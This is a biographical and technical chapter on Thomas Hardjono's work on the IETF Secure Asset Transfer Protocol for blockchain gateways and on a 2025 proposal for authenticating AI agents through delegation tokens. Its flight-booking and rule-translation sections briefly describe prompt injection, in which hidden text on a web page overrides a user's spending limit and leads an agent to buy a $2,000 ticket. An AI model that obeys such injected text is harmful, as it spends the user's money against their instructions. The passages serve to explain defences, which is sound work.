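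The chapter on linking blockchains compares them with the early Internet. The Internet's designers wanted it to survive the loss of some of its parts and to connect many kinds of network, which required common rules for exchanging data. Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland argued that blockchains also need common rules, including one transaction format that every network understands and a minimum set of operations that every network supports. Hardjono was already working on such a standard.

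### The Secure Asset Transfer Protocol

An early version of the standard was called the Open Digital Asset Protocol, and *DLT Gateway Crash Recovery Mechanism* (Belchior, Correia and Hardjono, 2021) used that name in March 2021. In September 2022, Hardjono and four other proponents asked the IETF for a meeting about forming a working group, in *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP)* (Hardjono, 2022). The IETF took comments on the proposed group until the end of January 2023, according to its *WG Review*, and later set up the group.

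One of his examples was the bill of lading, a shipping company's receipt for cargo that also entitles its holder to collect the goods. An exporter may hold a digital bill on a private shipping network, while the bank paying for the cargo uses a separate trade finance network and cannot see the bill. Copying the bill to the bank's network would let two people claim the same cargo, and deleting the original first could leave nobody with a claim. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (satp) Internet Drafts*, requires that an asset be valid in only one network at a time.

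*Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP) Core* (Hargreaves, Hardjono and colleagues, 2026) puts a computer called a gateway in front of each network. The two gateways must first verify each other's keys and owners, and the identities of the exporter and the bank. They then use a two-phase commit, a method from database design in which both sides prepare and confirm that they can finish before either does anything irreversible.

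| Step | Bill in the shipping network | Bill in the finance network | If the transfer stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gateways agree on the terms | Exporter holds it | None | Nothing to undo |
| 2. The sending gateway locks the bill and sends a signed statement that it has done so | Locked | None | Sending gateway unlocks the bill |
| 3. On request, the receiving gateway creates a new bill and assigns it to itself | Locked | Gateway holds it | Sending gateway unlocks the old bill, and receiving gateway cancels the new one |
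| 4. The sending gateway destroys the old bill and sends signed proof | Destroyed | Gateway holds it | Too late to cancel |
| 5. The receiving gateway assigns the new bill to the bank and confirms | Destroyed | Bank holds it | Transfer complete |

After step 3, both networks briefly contain a version of the bill, but the exporter cannot use the locked one and the bank does not have the new one yet. The protocol therefore prevents two people from using the asset at once.

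The lock has a time limit, 120 seconds in the sample messages. If the limit is too short, the transfer will fail before the gateways can commit to it. A longer limit keeps the exporter from using the bill for more time if the transfer stalls.

The riskiest point is step 4. If the sending gateway destroys the old bill but crashes before sending the proof, the receiving gateway receives no proof, treats the transfer as failed and cancels the new bill. The bill then exists in neither network, which is what the protocol is meant to prevent. The core protocol has no procedure for resuming an interrupted transfer.

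*Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (SATP) Gateway Crash Recovery Mechanism* (Belchior, Correia and colleagues, 2026), a separate draft with Hardjono as fourth author, proposes a way for gateways to recover from crashes. Each gateway writes a log entry before and after every operation. When a crashed gateway restarts, it sends the other gateway its latest entry, receives the entries it missed and continues from there. If it does not restart in time, a backup can take over, provided the crashed gateway's certificate lists the backup as an authorized replacement.

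In the case of the missing bill, the sending gateway would read in the log that the other side had abandoned the transfer. It would then have to issue the old bill again, because the only way to reverse a blockchain transaction is to make a new one with the opposite effect. This works only if the shipping network lets a gateway recreate a bill it has destroyed.

The recovery procedure handles crashes, but it assumes that both gateways are trustworthy and that nobody has altered or lost the logs. A dishonest receiving gateway could wait for step 4 and then keep the new bill. The exporter's side would have signed messages to show a court, but not the bill. The working group leaves the necessary legal agreements to the networks and advises operators to deal only with reliable gateways. Everyone behind a gateway has to rely on that one machine, as Kerberos users rely on a central server.

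In October 2026 none of this was a finished standard. The working group had sent drafts of the architecture, the core protocol and a set of use cases to the IETF's steering group, and all three were waiting for approval from the responsible area director, according to the IETF's *Secure Asset Transfer Protocol (satp)*. Hardjono is an author of all three and the first-named author of the architecture. The group had moved their deadlines to November 2026, from July 2025 for the architecture and December 2024 for the other two. Only the core protocol is due to become a formal standard, while the other two are informational. The working group had not adopted the crash recovery draft, so the core protocol could become a standard before the IETF agrees on what a gateway should do after a crash.

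## The 2025 proposal for delegating authority to AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can carry out a task in several steps, such as finding flights, comparing them and buying one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for people to authorize such agents and for websites to check that authorization. Hardjono wrote it with seven co-authors in January 2025. Tobin South of MIT is the first author, Hardjono the third and Pentland the last. That July, the group, without Dazza Greenwood, made the same case in *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver.

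A website often cannot tell whether a visitor is an AI agent, whom the agent works for, or what that person has allowed it to do. Some agents make this worse by posing as their users. OpenAI's Operator, which worked through a web browser, kept the user's logins as cookies, small files that websites use to recognize someone who has already signed in. In the position paper, South and colleagues called this insecure because it limits the user's ability to restrict or withdraw access, or to check afterwards what the agent did. Websites can try to block all bots, but then they also turn away an agent buying a ticket for a customer.

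### OpenID Connect and the three tokens

The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, a layer on OAuth 2.0 that lets a website confirm who a user is. When Alice signs in to a shop with her Google account, OpenID Connect works like this:

1. The shop sends her browser to Google, which acts as the OpenID provider.
2. Alice logs in there.
3. Google issues an ID token, a signed record containing an identifier for Alice, the name of the shop and an expiry time.
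4. The shop checks Google's signature and logs her in. It can also ask Google for more details, such as her email address.

South and colleagues added the agent to this arrangement. Alice logs in to her provider, registers her agent there and then signs a delegation token, a record that she has authorized this agent to act within stated limits. A website that deals with the agent can check three tokens:

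| Token | Issuer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | OpenID provider | Alice's identity, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | OpenID provider | A unique identifier for the agent, and optionally its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | Alice | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the agent, and an expiry time or a place to check whether she has withdrawn it |

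The references can be hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that trusted computing uses. They tie the permission to one user and one agent, so nobody can attach it to a different agent's ID.

The agent's listed limitations can matter as much as its name. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own credentials. The agent can read text but cannot process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and recommends a diagnosis without it. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

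It is less clear who signs the delegation token. In the main text, the user signs it to prove that they knowingly agreed. But an ordinary login does not give users a signing key, and in an appendix the OpenID provider issues the token instead. An intruder who took over the provider could then create delegations that no user had approved, much as an intruder who takes over a Kerberos server can create tickets.

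A thief could also copy genuine tokens and use them with a different agent. The appendix describes an earlier remedy by co-author Alan Chan and others, who proposed signing the agent's ID and its output together. But any later change to the output, even a harmless one, makes the signature invalid.

Two agents can use the same tokens to check each other. Suppose a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent, and the two have different providers. The insurer's agent sends the hospital agent's credentials to the hospital's provider to be checked. That provider confirms with the insurer's provider that the insurer's agent is genuine before answering.

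### Booking a flight with a spending limit

The paper's main example is an agent that books a holiday. Alice could give the agent her card number and tell it to spend no more than $600. The limit would then hold only if the language model followed her instructions. A malicious web page could contain hidden text meant to override them, an attack known as prompt injection.

South and colleagues proposed leaving the card details with the booking site and having the site enforce the limit. With some figures added for illustration, the purchase would go like this:

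1. Alice saves her card on the booking site. She signs a delegation token that lets her agent buy flights there for up to $600 until Friday.
2. The agent finds a flight for $540 and sends the site the three tokens.
3. The site checks the signatures and the expiry time, and confirms that the delegation token refers to the other two and that Alice has not withdrawn it.
4. The site compares the price with the limit, charges the card and records the purchase under both Alice's identifier and the agent's.

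If a malicious page tricks the agent into choosing a $2,000 ticket, the site refuses the sale. The agent also cannot leak the card number, because the number was never shared with it.

The limit is harder to enforce across several sites. If Alice's token is valid at two of them, the agent could spend $540 at each, since neither site has a record of the other's sales. *Provable Authority*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that could prevent this. Before each transaction, a central record sets aside part of the total allowance, then issues a credential that works only once.

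The tokens could also help settle disputes. Under the law of agency, a person can be responsible for a representative's unauthorized acts if the representative reasonably appeared to have authority. A booking site that received the $600 limit could hardly argue that a $2,000 purchase appeared to be authorized. South and colleagues expected verifiable delegation to reduce the need to rely on appearances, but were unsure how the law would adapt to AI agents.

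### Limits on tasks and limits on resources

Many instructions are vaguer than a spending limit, which is easy to check because a price is a number. South and colleagues distinguished task scoping, which limits what an agent may do (for example, "draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and accounts it may use.

Hardjono and his co-authors proposed controlling agents mainly through limits on the resources they can use, and treating limits on their tasks as guidance. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit, such as making a folder read-only, with the same result every time. It does not have to judge what the agent is trying to do, so the limit still holds if someone tricks the model or the model pursues the wrong goal. Deciding whether a particular step belongs to a task such as drafting a financial report is much harder.

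Formal rules can become long, and they differ from one computer system to another. Most people would rather give instructions in plain language. The paper therefore proposes that a language model translate those instructions into formal rules. In its example, a user lets the agent work on the folders for "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders. The model lists the project's folders, blocks one called "financials2023" and shows the user the result to correct or approve.

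The translation can contain errors. If last year's salaries are in a folder called "misc", the model may leave that folder open, and a user checking a list of 200 folders may not notice. South and colleagues acknowledged that people miss such errors and that longer rules are harder to check. An attacker could also target the translation with a prompt injection, and rules can become outdated when someone adds new files. South and colleagues left tests of the translation's reliability to future work.

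The system could instead ask the user about any request that the rules don't cover. But people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget. A single instruction could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds, so the user has to set limits in advance.

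A person with several agents would have to set these limits for each one. The January paper suggests User-Managed Access (UMA) for this, so that Alice could set her rules in one place and have them passed on to all her agents. It treats the agents as resource servers, the role that the clinic and the fitness company had in the earlier UMA example. This is an awkward fit because UMA rules normally control who may reach a resource, so here they would most naturally control who may use Alice's agents. To limit what her agents do on other websites, either the agents would have to enforce the rules on themselves or the websites would have to check the rules too. The paper gives the idea one paragraph and doesn't settle this.

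### Comparison with the 1993 work

Preferring resource limits looks like a reversal of Hardjono's work at ATR, where he and colleagues proposed task-delegation as an alternative to handing over only access rights. In the earlier office example, the 2025 approach would give the assistant a key that opens only the drawer with the March accounts. The other drawers would stay locked whatever the assistant intended, but the assistant could still misuse the March accounts.

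The two positions overlap, since the 2025 delegation token can also describe the agent's task and the 1993 design also relied on servers to guard their resources. However, neither 2025 paper cites the 1993 work. The only Hardjono publications they cite are the 2015 UMA specification and a 2019 article on access to personal data. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the 2025 design developed from the earlier one.

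### Sign-ins and tracking

South and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of OpenID Connect. Alice might have to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip these sign-ins by presenting its tokens directly, but the services would have less assurance that the tokens are still valid.

The OpenID provider could also see which services Alice's agents use and build a profile of her. One defence they mentioned is to give each service a different identifier for her. That makes it harder for the services to compare records, but the provider can still link the identifiers.

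Hardjono and his coauthors considered verifiable credentials as an alternative to OpenID Connect. These are signed statements that a user or their agent can store and show directly to a service, revealing only the facts it needs. No single provider has to take part in every exchange. But OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and withdrawing permission, so they expected a mixture of the two to be most practical.

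A service can also learn a lot from the request itself. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), identity consultant Heather Flanagan gives the example of someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She warns that agents could reveal such details and that different services might connect them. The risk applies to the delegation token because South and colleagues suggested including a summary of the agent's goal to help websites direct the agent to the right pages.

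In the position paper, South and colleagues also respond to broader criticisms that the system would slow innovation, strengthen large identity providers and prove impractical for small developers. They argue that "perfect should not be the enemy of good", and that even an imperfect system would improve security and could be refined later. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about slower innovation, but it is less convincing about large providers, since a login system that most websites depend on is hard to replace.

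### Authorized but unwanted actions

A valid token does not prove that the user wanted a particular action. Suppose Alice asks for a flight to Portland, Oregon, and her agent buys a $540 ticket to Portland, Maine. The agent is genuine and the price is under the limit, so every check succeeds. The booking site would record a purchase made with Alice's authority.

In the OpenID Foundation paper, South lists a related problem as unsolved, which is that there is no established way to verify automatically that an agent's actions keep matching its goals. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the same paper describes, partly addresses this problem. Alice first signs a record of her general instruction, then a second record of the exact purchase. She could notice the wrong Portland before signing the second record. But for purchases she has approved in advance, the agent can create the second record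 itself if the conditions are met, and the mistaken purchase could go through.

Tokens also don't help when an agent never presents them. An agent that clicks through a website as a person would can bypass the controls on the site's programming interface. South points to Web Bot Auth, a proposal that lets operators sign their agents' web requests. The signature identifies the operator's platform but does not show what the user has permitted.

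### Chains of agents

Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes part of a task to another. In an example from O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, a bank's planning agent produces a daily summary for senior finance staff. It has one agent draw the charts and another review the text. The charting agent does not need data on individual accounts, and the reviewing agent does not need the underlying financial model, but both may receive more than they need unless something narrows their access.

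Under the January paper's proposal, the second agent restates its limits in a precise form, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves them. This creates a useful record, but it does not by itself let an outside website verify that the second agent has no more authority than the first.

Ding, Horster and Petersen dealt with a similar problem in 1996, when they reviewed ways to tie each delegation token to the one before it. Thirty years later there was still no common format for agents. The IETF's August 2026 draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* notes that existing tokens typically fix an agent's permissions when they are issued. These tokens have no built-in way to narrow the permissions at each step while letting anyone verify the whole chain.

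South compares two approaches. In the first, an agent asks a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates. This makes permission easier to withdraw, but adds a delay at every step. In the second, the agent narrows the token itself without contacting the server, using formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits. If Alice then withdraws permission, there is no immediate way to tell every agent further down the chain. Limiting how many times each token can be used would reduce the damage.

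Xue (2026) later combined several OAuth extensions in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* to cover delegation through more than one agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another later proposal, VERA, which can revoke a single delegation in a network. Access to a shared agent continues as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it.

### Uptake

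According to South and colleagues, developers had begun to build prototypes by the time of the position paper, partly in response to early versions of the work. Many used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to tools and data, or Google's protocol for communication between agents. The prototypes mostly handled logins and basic permissions, and did little to identify individual agents.

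The OpenID Foundation's paper of October 2025 cites the January paper in recommending that agents act under explicit delegated authority instead of posing as their users. Its preferred method is a single access token that names both the user and the agent, which is simpler than the January paper's three tokens. It concludes that existing OAuth methods work well within one organization but may fall short when agents work across several, or for several people at once. If a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat, for example, it might reveal salaries that only the director is allowed to see.

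This is not independent support, because South was the lead editor and Pentland and Greenwood also took part. Hardjono is not among the authors or contributors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents both papers in its Loyal Agents project with Consumer Reports, but that is not independent support either, because Pentland is also at Stanford.

The proposal has drawn some interest from outside this group. *Provable Authority* discusses it alongside payment protocols from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* includes authenticated delegation among current approaches. Standards work has often taken a different approach. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, reports that the main response has been to treat agents as workloads, meaning running programs with their own machine identities, rather than as users. This identifies the program but leaves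 another mechanism to handle the user's permission.

The IETF drafts closest to the proposal had mixed results. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed naming the agent when it asks for a user's permission, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommended ways to apply existing standards to agents. A working group on workload identity adopted that draft, then replaced it with its own version in September. South and colleagues had also favoured existing standards, but that alone is weak evidence that they influenced the draft, since OAuth was already widely used.

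Others were still working out what the standards should cover. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on tracing what agents do for users. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session with that name took place at its November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. The OAuth working group met in September to discuss whether some of its old assumptions still held for agents. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautioned that discussing a proposal there did not make it an accepted standard.

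The July 2026 version of MCP clarified its use of OAuth and OpenID Connect in six ways, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. None of these efforts appears to have adopted the three-token design itself.

### Hardjono's part and his views on AI

Neither 2025 paper specifies who contributed which part. Hardjono probably contributed the passage on UMA, since it cites two of his publications and he is the only one of the eight authors who co-wrote the UMA specification. The agent-ID token draws on earlier work that Chan led.

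Two searches of a preprint archive and one of the web found no talks, posts or later papers of Hardjono's own on AI agents. None of the searches was specifically for his views on AI risk. His clearest public position on agent safety is therefore one he shares with his co-authors, that people should not rely on a model's good behaviour alone and that the services it uses should enforce limits that still hold if the model fails.
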